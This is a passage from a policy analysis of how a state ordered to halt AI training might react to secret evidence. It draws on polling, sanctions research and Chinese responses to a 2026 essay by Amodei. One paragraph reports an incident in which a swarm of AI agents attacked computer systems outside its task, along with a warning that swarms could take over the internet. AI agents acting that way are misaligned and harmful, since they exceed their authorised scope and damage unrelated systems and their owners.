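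Six weeks later the Levada Center interviewed 1,600 Russians in their homes. The answers in its *Poisoning the Skripals* come from the roughly 85 percent who had heard of the case.

| Who poisoned the Skripals? | October 2018 |
|---|---|
| Russian intelligence agencies | 3% |
| British intelligence agencies | 28% |
| It could have been anyone | 56% |
| Difficult to say | 13% |

Publishing the evidence clearly did not win Russians over. But Levada's table has no data on this question from March, before the footage came out, so we can't tell from it whether the evidence changed anyone's mind. The evidence could have raised the share blaming Russia from, say, 1 percent to 3, or had no effect.

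The 56 percent are more interesting than the 3 percent, because most Russians didn't accept that Britain had poisoned the Skripals but believed nobody could know who had. Roman Dobrokhotov, whose website The Insider helped expose one of the suspects, told the BBC that the mockery was meant to produce this doubt. A government accused on secret evidence could produce it more easily, since outsiders really wouldn't be able to know whether the accusation was true.

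The poll also probably understates how many Russians suspected their own side. *Do Russians Really Believe Moscow Didn't Interfere Abroad?* (Volkov, 2018) draws on dozens of focus groups that Volkov and his Levada colleagues moderated. Participants began by denying Russian involvement in the poisoning, the war in eastern Ukraine or the American election. When moderators pressed them about what was "really" going on, many admitted that Russia might have been involved. Few expressed regret, and one typical answer was "We poisoned him, so what?"

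Volkov doesn't think fear of the authorities fully explains the gap. In his view, people repeated the official version because they saw themselves as taking part in an information war with the West. When the conversation turned to foreign pressure, even people sceptical of the leadership sided with it against the West. Focus groups can't show how common these attitudes were, but they suggest that better evidence could have changed what Russians privately believed without making them any less hostile to Britain.

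People in B might find it harder to shrug off evidence of a dangerous AI model if they became convinced that the model threatened their own families. A Russian, by contrast, could think that poisoning a traitor was justified and lose nothing by it.

Some of the evidence in the Skripal case remained secret even during the British public inquiry, which held closed hearings without the press or most of the participants, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Dawn Sturgess (Lord Hughes) Independent Inquiry*. In December 2025 the inquiry's chair, a former Supreme Court judge, concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia still denied any involvement, GDN Online reported.

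### Bans on Huawei

Salisbury shows more about how people react to an accusation than to a restriction, because expelling diplomats took nothing away from ordinary Russians. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, faced something closer to a halt. In August 2018 Australia shut it out of the country's 5G mobile networks by barring suppliers that might have to obey a foreign government. The Australian government explained the risk but published no evidence that Huawei had spied. The United States spent years urging its allies to exclude Huawei too, and the company's executives responded by asking for proof.

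In early 2020 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points built for the police. They had shared the details with Britain and Germany but did not publish them, and Huawei denied the claim. The most detailed public evidence came from a British board that oversaw checks of Huawei's equipment. Both critics and defenders of Huawei could quote the board's March 2019 report, which found serious flaws in the company's software but said Britain's cyber security agency did not think the Chinese state had put them there.

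In May 2019 the US government also barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. Chinese consumers could respond by buying a Huawei phone, so sales may offer a way to measure their reaction. The research company Canalys estimated that Huawei's phone shipments in China were 31 percent higher in the second quarter of 2019 than a year earlier and 66 percent higher in the third, while the Chinese market as a whole shrank.

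Patriotism probably explains some of this, and Canalys noted that some retailers advertised Huawei as the patriotic choice. But shipments had already grown 41 percent in the first quarter, before the ban. Huawei also had a strong commercial reason to push sales at home, because the ban cut its new phones off from Google's apps and made them hard to sell abroad.

Even a clean measure of patriotic buying would not show how much of it was a reaction to secrecy. The May order rested partly on public criminal charges that Huawei had misled banks about its business in Iran, and Chinese buyers may have been angry about the ban, the charges or the arrest of the founder's daughter in Canada. No comparable Chinese company faced a similar ban backed by fully published evidence, so there is nothing to compare the figures with.

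Chinese people also had a better reason to be suspicious than the secrecy. About a week after the May order, President Trump called Huawei very dangerous and then said it could be included in a trade deal with China. A government that sincerely feared spying would be unlikely to offer that.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a sincere imposer would offer to lift the halt in return for trade concessions 10 percent of the time, and one acting on a pretext would do so 50 percent of the time. The offer alone would lower an undecided person's belief that A is sincere from 50 percent to about 17 percent, whereas secrecy alone would lower it to 42 percent. Such an offer would make the halt look like a pretext even if A published all its evidence.

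### An American accusation about copied models

The most recent case involves AI directly. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common and often legitimate, but American companies' terms of use restrict it.

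The NSA, CISA and FBI published details along with their conclusion. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied, the abilities they wanted and roughly when they did it. It also describes how the companies allegedly hid their requests by spreading them over many providers and using a grey market of intermediaries ("transfer stations"). The agencies were more guarded about Beijing's role, writing only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this means awareness, not direction.

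However, the sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records or sample requests, and they don't explain how the agencies know. A reader learns exactly what the agencies believe but can't check most of it. This is a middle position between secrecy and disclosure, and anyone imposing a halt who wanted to look open without exposing their sources would probably disclose about this much.

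Critics can check published details, and at least one of the agencies' details looks wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek did release later versions of V3, so the agencies may just have got the dates wrong. Even so, an error like this in the published grounds for a halt would give B's government an easy way to discredit the rest.

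China's commerce ministry didn't use that opening, at least in the reply in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and that Washington wanted a monopoly on computing power. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation".

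Apart from the word "groundless", almost all of this concerns motives and double standards. Publishing account records would not address that criticism, because the ministry's main complaint was that the Americans were treating ordinary behaviour as an offence. Some evidence was already public. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The report described DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts to extract training data.

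The accusers' own conduct also made it easier to call the accusation a pretext. *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) noted that artists, authors and publishers were suing American AI companies for training on copyrighted work. A halt would invite the same objection if A's laboratories were training models as dangerous as the one A wanted to stop.

The ministry's statement is evidence of how Beijing chose to argue, not of what Chinese people believed. It does suggest that B's government would have a reply ready no matter how much A disclosed.

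### When showing the evidence fails

Two well-known cases from before the AI disputes suggest that accusations that come with evidence are not received much better than those without it, so secrecy probably doesn't cause most of the backlash.

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon complex. Their analysis suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency showed the governments on its board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste. The meeting was closed, so the public did not see the photographs.

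The photographs helped persuade the board to call on North Korea to let inspectors into the sites within a month. North Korea replied that the sites were ordinary military facilities and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended that decision in June, after talks with the United States.

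North Korea's leaders presumably already knew what was at the two sites, so they could learn from the photographs how much the Americans knew, but not whether the accusation was true. The same would apply to B's government if it were secretly running the project that A had discovered. Disclosure can change the minds of people who don't already know the answer. In North Korea, those people were the public, who had no independent press to tell them about the photographs.

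The American case against Iraq was wrong. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the UN Security Council with satellite photographs, recordings of Iraqi officers and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Iraq rejected the presentation. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

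Powell seems to have believed most of what he said, so Iraq also shows that a sincere imposer can be mistaken. People in B would have to ask both whether A was sincere and whether it was right. If they were 86 percent sure that A was sincere, but thought sincere imposers were right only 70 percent of the time, they would put the chance of a real danger at about 60 percent.

Memories of Iraq also make later evidence less persuasive. In March 2018, British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn cited the flawed Iraq intelligence when he urged caution over Salisbury. Someone who remembers Powell may think that an imposer acting on a pretext would publish misleading evidence far more often than 5 percent of the time. At 25 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, publication raises an undecided person's belief only from 50 to 55 percent, and a hostile person's from 10 to 12.

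Secrecy then also does less damage, lowering the undecided person's belief only to 48 percent. If people in B assume that A would fake its evidence, A loses little by hiding it. Secrecy probably adds most to the reaction in a country that is unsure about the country imposing the halt but would take published evidence seriously, such as a wary ally. Between open rivals like A and B, most of the hostility would probably exist without the secrecy.

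### The experiment that would settle it

None of these cases shows how the same public reacts to the same restriction with and without the evidence, but a survey experiment could. The survey experiments in the sanctions research come close. Frye varied whether Russians heard the reason for sanctions, and Grossman and colleagues varied the type of sanction and who imposed it, but neither study varied whether the accused country could see the evidence.

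The survey would need a nationally representative sample in a country with serious AI laboratories. Respondents would read a realistic news report about a foreign order to stop training, identical except for what it said about the evidence. Researchers would assign each person at random to one of these versions:

- The imposer has published the evidence, and the report summarises it.
- The respondent's own government has read the evidence, but the public can't.
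- Nobody in the respondent's country may see the evidence.
- There is no order, only a report about the country's AI laboratories.

The difference in reaction between the version with published evidence and the one with no order would measure the effect of the restriction itself, and the further difference when the evidence is fully secret would measure what secrecy adds. The version in which only the government has seen the file would show whether a trusted official at home seeing the evidence can make up for the public not seeing it.

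Afterwards, respondents would rate their own government and the imposer separately and say whether the country should comply. They should also say whether they think the imposer is sincere and whether they think it is right. Researchers would need to ask about trust in the imposer a week or two beforehand, so that the question doesn't affect the other answers. They could then check whether secrecy matters most to the undecided.

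The published evidence should be strong for some respondents and weak for others, because otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of publishing from the effect of the evidence's quality. Half of each group should also read their own government's denial, because in a real dispute hardly anyone would see A's evidence without hearing B's answer. The Salisbury mockery, for example, began within hours.

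Such a survey would have to be large. Judging from the spread of answers in Frye's January 2017 survey, each group would need about 800 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points on his five-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take more than 3,000 per group. A study with a few hundred people per group could easily miss a real effect of secrecy.

People reading about an imaginary halt may be calmer than people living through one. Pollsters could partly address this by asking the same questions before and after the imposing state releases evidence in a real dispute. If Levada had asked Russians in March 2018 who poisoned the Skripals, it could have compared the answers with its October figures to see how far opinion had moved since the footage came out.

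## Predicting how the government will explain the halt at home

Hardly anyone in State B would read the order to stop training. Most people would hear about it, and an explanation for it, from their government or from newspapers that follow the government's lead. A government that wants to resist can use the familiar containment narrative, which presents a restriction as a foreign plan to keep the country weak. China's commerce ministry used a version of it against the American accusation about copied models. A forecaster can often predict much of the explanation, because governments build it from a few standard parts and from things the imposer has already said.

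### The parts of a containment narrative

President Putin used all the parts in a single speech on 18 March 2014, twelve days after the first American sanctions over Crimea. He blamed the pressure on Western countries led by the United States. He said they wanted to punish Russia for its independence, and he traced this policy of containment back to the eighteenth century. He also asked whether the West was counting on a "fifth column" of "national traitors" to make trouble inside Russia.

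Naming a foreign country as the source of the halt matters because people find it hard to get angry with a technical committee. State B's order comes from a treaty body, but its government would much rather talk about State A. If the body has promised not to reveal where the evidence came from, it can neither confirm nor deny A's role, and B's government can blame whichever country its citizens like least. In this example, the government would be right to name A. But if the evidence had come from a neutral country or an unhappy engineer in B, the body still couldn't correct the mistake, because ruling out A would leave fewer possible sources.

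If the treaty body published its finding, people could compare the order with the danger. Stopping one model makes sense if that model can help design a pathogen, while stopping every laboratory in the country might look excessive. When the finding is secret, nobody outside the treaty body can tell whether the order goes further than the danger requires. B's government can then attribute a foreign motive to the halt by saying that the order goes exactly as far as a competitor would want.

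People who can't see the evidence for an accusation can only judge it by earlier accusations, and their government chooses which earlier ones to mention. The Chinese government could bring up the "century of humiliation" taught in Chinese schools, the period from the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949 when foreign powers forced China to open its ports and give up territory. Governments of countries without such a history can cite the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

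Secrecy probably does the most harm when the government presents domestic critics as helpers of a foreign power. If someone in B defends the halt but admits they haven't seen the evidence, they would seem to be taking a rival's word over their own government's. If they hint that they have seen it, the security services will want to know who showed it to them. A's evidence came from inside one of B's laboratories, so the security services also have a real leak to investigate, and any researcher there who has voiced concerns about safety is an obvious suspect. If the evidence were published, people who defend the halt could at least cite it.

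A government that intends to obey has good reason not to claim that A is trying to cripple the country. The more loudly B's president makes that complaint, the worse it looks to shut the laboratories down. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his country that the missiles had done their job and could be withdrawn, because the Americans had promised not to invade Cuba. B's president might similarly say that B agreed to the halt in exchange for some concession from A.

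Secrecy even makes it easier to save face. B's government could announce that its own scientists had found a problem and recommended a pause. A could hardly contradict this without discussing evidence it had asked everyone to keep secret.

### When people believe it

Governments tell the containment story more often than people accept it. Frye's surveys showed that the Kremlin hadn't convinced everyone that foreigners were to blame for the economy. Russians could check that story against their own wages and shop prices. People in B would find their government's story much harder to check, since nothing in daily life shows whether a training run was dangerous.

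In a survey experiment in India, Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, exposed respondents to competing accounts of human rights sanctions. A sanctioning country typically presents itself as a defender of human rights, while the target's government calls the sanctions an attack on its sovereignty and interests. Hearing both accounts made people less supportive of human rights and less sympathetic to antigovernment protesters. Liou concludes that the target government's message tends to be more persuasive.

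People's sense that the sanctioning country was a threat seems to have driven much of this. That part of the result is less certain than the rest, because Liou randomized the messages but not how threatened people felt. The evidence from India is still useful, since most sanctions research comes from authoritarian countries. Even in a democracy where newspapers print A's explanation next to the government's reply, A may lose the argument.

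Liou also ran an experiment in the United States, where human rights messages made people more willing to sanction the governments responsible for abuses. An imposer that tests its case on its own citizens could therefore badly overestimate how well that case will persuade people in the country it wants to stop.

Survey data from the Arab world show a similar reaction and suggest where it will be strongest. Political scientists combined four rounds of the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, from 2010 to 2019, in which respondents rated how suitable democracy was for their country from 1 to 10. They estimated that sanctions intended to promote democracy or human rights lowered these ratings by 2.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the statistical model. Sanctions with other aims did not lower them, and in most models were associated with higher support for democracy. The drop was steeper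 where schools and media carried more patriotic content, though this was clear in only two of three models.

The researchers conclude that patriotic indoctrination is a condition for turning hostility outward, which is too strong a claim for these data:

- The estimates rest on only four countries under such sanctions (Egypt, Lebanon, Libya and Yemen), and two of those had civil wars.
- Average support for democracy was only slightly lower under sanctions before the researchers made any adjustments, so most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustments.
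- To separate cause from effect, they used countries' voting records at the UN to predict which ones would face sanctions. This works only if the votes have no other connection with what people think of democracy. But a government that often votes against Washington may also teach its citizens to distrust Western democracy.

Patriotic content did not rise sharply when sanctions began. It stayed level in Egypt and Lebanon, and it fell in Libya and Yemen as the state broke down. Governments seem to draw on what schools and television have been teaching for years, so a forecaster can study B's textbooks and news bulletins long before anyone orders a halt.

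Both Indians and Arabs turned against the cause the sanctions were meant to serve. A halt in the name of AI safety could likewise make people in B think worse of AI safety, and that attitude might outlast the halt. A poll on approval of the government, opinion of A or support for compliance would not measure this change. A could insist that the halt protects everyone, including the people of B, but that may not prevent the backlash, since human rights sanctions are also supposed to protect the people of the country they target.

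### China's answer to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The essay is the closest thing so far to a test of how a government with serious AI laboratories would talk about a halt, although Amodei had no power to order one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress. Since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and he feared it would outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

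Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training", so he was asking for much less than the order State B receives.

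In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei combined a slowdown with chip controls because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slowed any further, in his view, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. He expects those projects to take risks with AI that acts outside its makers' intentions, which he believes American companies are working to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects avoided such accidents, he thinks they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

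Finke estimates that the United States leads by seven months. With that lead, American companies could lose at most seven months to safety work without falling behind, and chip controls that extended the lead to twelve months would give them five more. Anthropic has described the alternative as a world in which Chinese companies use American computing power to catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

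The argument is coherent, but it depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities China would lead in and by how much. The argument also gives China little reason to cooperate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

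The day after the essay appeared, an editorial in the Global Times, a combative state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The editorial said the proposal's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and keep China out of global AI governance, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. It also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

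The newspaper also interviewed Chinese experts, and the Russian state news service Sputnik reported their remarks in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan of a Shenzhen research institute said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is.

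China's foreign ministry was much milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned on 14 September against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development of AI. He named neither Amodei nor the United States in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, which may explain the restraint.

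The commerce ministry's reply is harder to establish. Stan, citing the Global Times, writes that the ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. But ABC News mentions the ministry only in connection with the advisory on copied models, so the quotation calls for some caution. It would be in character, since in July the ministry called American plans to investigate Chinese AI companies "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). A forecaster who had read the July statement could have predicted most of the September one.

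Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, was the longest attack. It describes itself as an investigation and concludes that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance. Much of its case is circumstantial. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and the company had just committed to buying vast amounts of computing power. Liu Dian of Fudan University, one of the experts interviewed, argued that stricter tests and audits would slow newcomers more than the leading companies.

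The table sorts the main claims and compares each with what Amodei wrote.

| Type of claim | Claim | Who made it | Basis in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The slowdown is a plan to hold back Chinese AI | Global Times editorial | Strong for the chip controls, weak for the slowdown |
| Motive | The US wants technological hegemony | Commerce ministry, according to Stan | Partial: Amodei wants an American lead but doesn't speak for the government |
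| Motive | AI companies are protecting their market position | Global Times investigation | None, though some American critics agreed |
| Evidence | The warnings are fear-mongering | Foreign ministry | None: Amodei explained his reasons in public |
| Unequal terms | China must cooperate while the US tries to slow it down | Xiang Ligang | Strong: Amodei asked for both |
| Unequal terms | Tests and audits would hurt newcomers most | Liu Dian | Partial: Amodei wants stricter checks, but Anthropic accepted them first |
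| Unequal terms | The US would exclude China from AI governance | Global Times editorial | Contradicted: Amodei wrote that global pacing needs China's cooperation |

Hardly any of this concerns evidence. Guo's charge of "fear-mongering" and Liu Shaoshan's remark about incentives both imply that the danger is exaggerated, but neither man addressed the incident that had alarmed Amodei. The critics didn't need the evidence to be secret, because they could talk about motives and fairness instead.

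Chinese officials dispute the facts when someone accuses a Chinese company of something specific. In its July statement, the commerce ministry pointed out that leading Chinese and American models had come out close together, which it took as a sign that the Chinese companies weren't relying on copying. An order to halt training in B would also rest on a specific accusation. If A kept the evidence secret, B's government would probably also claim that there is none.

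Much of the Global Times's narrative came from the demands in Amodei's essay. The most damaging passage was his prediction that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", which let the newspaper cite a plan to hold China back without inventing one. The newspaper added the claim that safety was a disguise, although Amodei gave detailed reasons for worrying about AI that had nothing to do with China and wanted American companies to slow down too. It also added the Cold War comparison, which blurred the difference between one company and the American government. President Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown that same weekend.

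The narrative would probably have appeared in some form without the chip controls. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes experts who accused both sides of the American debate of trying to contain China. Their accusation extended to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had rejected a moratorium on AI development. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, the narrative can't depend much on what Amodei asked for. His demands probably mattered more for how believable it was.

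Chinese coverage of the March 2023 open letter, in which researchers and executives called for a six-month pause, would make a good comparison. That letter did not ask for chip controls on China. If Chinese newspapers treated it as a safety proposal, the demands in Amodei's essay are more to blame for the reaction in 2026.

The newspaper's reports lacked one standard part of the narrative, the accusation that Chinese scientists were helping the Americans, presumably because China faced no order that anyone might have wanted to obey. They quoted American critics instead. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, had called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape regulation for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that his company was winning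 the race. B's newspapers would likewise quote A's own citizens, whom A would find harder to dismiss than B's ministers.

The episode is weak evidence of what Chinese people believed. The statements quoted here come largely from English-language articles, and the newspaper is so much harsher than the foreign ministry that it is a poor guide to official policy. A related commentary did circulate on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, according to Stan. But Beijing could reject Amodei's proposal without giving anything up, whereas B's government would have to choose between obeying an order and defying it.

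### Questions to ask about State B

- Does the government intend to obey? If B's president has privately decided to comply, expect talk of responsibility, a concession from A or a pause on the advice of B's own scientists. Expect the containment narrative if the president is preparing to refuse, or wants a better offer first.
- What has A already said about B? Speeches, bills and company essays about staying ahead of B are the raw material. If A restricts chip sales to B and openly says that this is meant to preserve its lead, B's government can show a motive just by quoting A.
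- Who else has to stop? If only B's laboratories must stop, the complaint about unequal terms is true and will probably come first. If A's must stop as well, B's government has to argue that the freeze favours whoever is ahead, which is harder to explain in a headline.
- What has B's government said about the dangers of AI? China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, so Beijing could hardly treat the whole subject as an American invention. If B's ministers have given similar warnings, they will probably attack A's motives and say little about the danger.
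- What do B's schools and news programmes teach about foreigners? A story of national humiliation that every adult learned at school needs only a reminder. If B has no such story, its government will probably have to borrow one, such as Iraq.
- Who in B would defend the order, and what could they point to? If the only defenders are safety researchers at the laboratory where the leak occurred, the government can call them A's helpers, and they won't be able to answer with evidence. A minister or a respected general who had read the file would be much harder to smear.

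## Judging whether public anger decides what the government does

Suppose State B's newspapers have convincingly presented the order as containment, and 70 percent of people want to defy it. A forecaster still doesn't know what B will do. Governments often ignore majorities, and some would defy a foreign order that their citizens had never heard of. To judge how much the anger matters, the forecaster first needs to estimate what B's leaders would do if the public stayed calm.

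If those leaders expect defiance to hurt them far more than compliance, perhaps because State A could cut off their supply of chips, public anger will change their decision only if it threatens them severely. If they already intend to defy State A, the anger just gives them a better excuse. Public opinion influences leaders most when they are close to undecided.

### How anger could reach a decision

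A leader may refuse a foreign demand for fear of looking weak, and political rivals can make that fear worse by promising to be tougher. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid to hold back and threatened sanctions if it tested its own. Benazir Bhutto, the opposition leader, took off her bangles at a rally and threw them to the crowd as a gift for Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, implying that he wasn't man enough to respond. Pakistan tested its weapons about two weeks after India's last test. But Sharif might well have gone ahead without her taunts, because Pakistan's main enemy had just tested nuclear weapons.

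Officials may also believe the containment narrative themselves. They went to the same schools as everyone else, and many have spent their careers studying the rival's worst behaviour. If they do believe it, the same belief would produce both the government's defiance and the public's anger, and an observer could easily mistake the anger for the cause of the defiance.

A government can also use anger as a bargaining tool. If B's president tells A that violent unrest will break out unless the terms improve, the president has a reason to let the anger grow. A forecaster might then see the largest crowds shortly before a deal.

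| How anger enters the decision | What a forecaster might see | Would a calmer public change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader fears looking weak | Public promises that would be embarrassing to break | Probably |
| Rivals outbid the leader | Opposition politicians or generals calling the leader soft | Probably, because the attacks would win fewer supporters |
| Officials believe the narrative | The same claims in private meetings and leaked papers | No |
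| The leader cites anger to get better terms | Protests that police allow, then stop once talks advance | Not much, though B might settle for less |

### The price of backing down

Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down an audience cost. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) used the idea to explain how a country convinces an opponent that it is serious. If voters will punish a leader for retreating from a public threat, the leader is less likely to bluff. Fearon suggested that democracies might therefore send more believable signals than dictatorships.

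Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested whether leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out. Americans in his survey experiment read about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then stayed out. The invasion ended the same way in both, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

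This backlash comes from breaking a promise, so B's president could avoid it by never promising to keep training, though people might still punish the president for obeying a rival. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found that leaders in real crises usually avoid clear threats so they won't be punished for failing to carry them out, and that the public cares more about results than about consistency.

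Leaders can also explain why they backed down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans were much more forgiving of a president who backed down because of new information. A president who has read A's file can tell the country that it changed the decision, without revealing what it says. If A has shown the file to nobody in B, the president has no new information to cite except A's word.

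### Tough talk and protest in China

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still worry about unrest or about colleagues who want their jobs. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on its territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, while the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. Both measured approval of the government's handling of the dispute.

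Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, which looks like an audience cost in a country without free elections. But vague threats raised approval even when the government did nothing afterwards. Approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by promising future success, and when it recalled the injustices foreign powers had inflicted on China.

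So B's government could denounce A loudly and still comply, as long as its language stayed vague. A forecaster should treat "we will resolutely defend our interests" very differently from "we will never switch off our data centres". But the experiments probably make compliance look easier than it would be. Their respondents judged a government that failed to use force, and few people are eager for war once it is close. Shutting down one's own laboratories on a rival's instructions is a more visible surrender than holding back from war.

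In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) tested what would make Chinese respondents more willing to accept their government backing down in a confrontation with Japan over disputed islands. People minded less if the government accepted United Nations mediation or pointed to the economic cost of fighting. American military threats did not help. If the same holds for a halt, B's president would find it easier to obey an international body than A, and would want A to keep quiet.

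Weiss's earlier *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) studies protests instead of surveys, comparing two crises with the United States. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, and Washington called it an accident. Beijing let students besiege the American embassy and provided buses to take them there. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. This time the authorities kept students off the streets, and they released the plane's 24 crew members after 11 days in return for a carefully worded letter of regret.

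Weiss argues that an authoritarian government takes a risk when it permits a nationalist protest, because the crowd may turn on the government and becomes harder to disperse as it grows. Foreigners can therefore infer that a government that permits a protest will be stubborn, and that one that stops a protest early wants a settlement. On this account, Beijing was choosing how much public anger to face.

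The argument relies on inferring officials' intentions from their actions. The embassy bombing killed more people and many Chinese thought it was deliberate, so Beijing may simply have found the 2001 protests easier to prevent. But the authorities have stopped very large protests too. In September 2012, people in more than 200 Chinese cities demonstrated against Japan's purchase of disputed islands from their private owner. The police allowed the protests for about a week and then shut them down, although Japan had not reversed the purchase. China did send more ships to the islands afterwards, so the episode wasn't only for show.

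For State B, the behaviour of police and censors is probably a better guide than the slogans. If censors delete calls to march on A's embassy, B's government likely wants to keep the option of a settlement.

### China's diplomacy after 12 September 2026

The weeks after Amodei's essay give a rough test of whether hostile official language rules out cooperation. Chinese officials and state media attacked the essay as an attempt to frighten people or hold China back. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay that same weekend naming six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime. The Communist Party therefore had a selfish reason to want AI under control, whatever it thought of Amodei's motives.

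Diplomats were already talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed at a summit in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. On 20 September, eight days after the essay appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Leaving them out spared both sides an argument over the most provocative demand in Amodei's essay.

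Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same ministry had promised countermeasures that month if Washington acted against Chinese companies over copied models.

By 26 September, the U.S. and Chinese governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they described the agreement differently at home. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said that the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese text used "AI" throughout. Each government could describe the agreement in its own terms because so little depended on the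 exact words. There is less room to do this with an order to stop a training run, because the chips either stop running or they don't.

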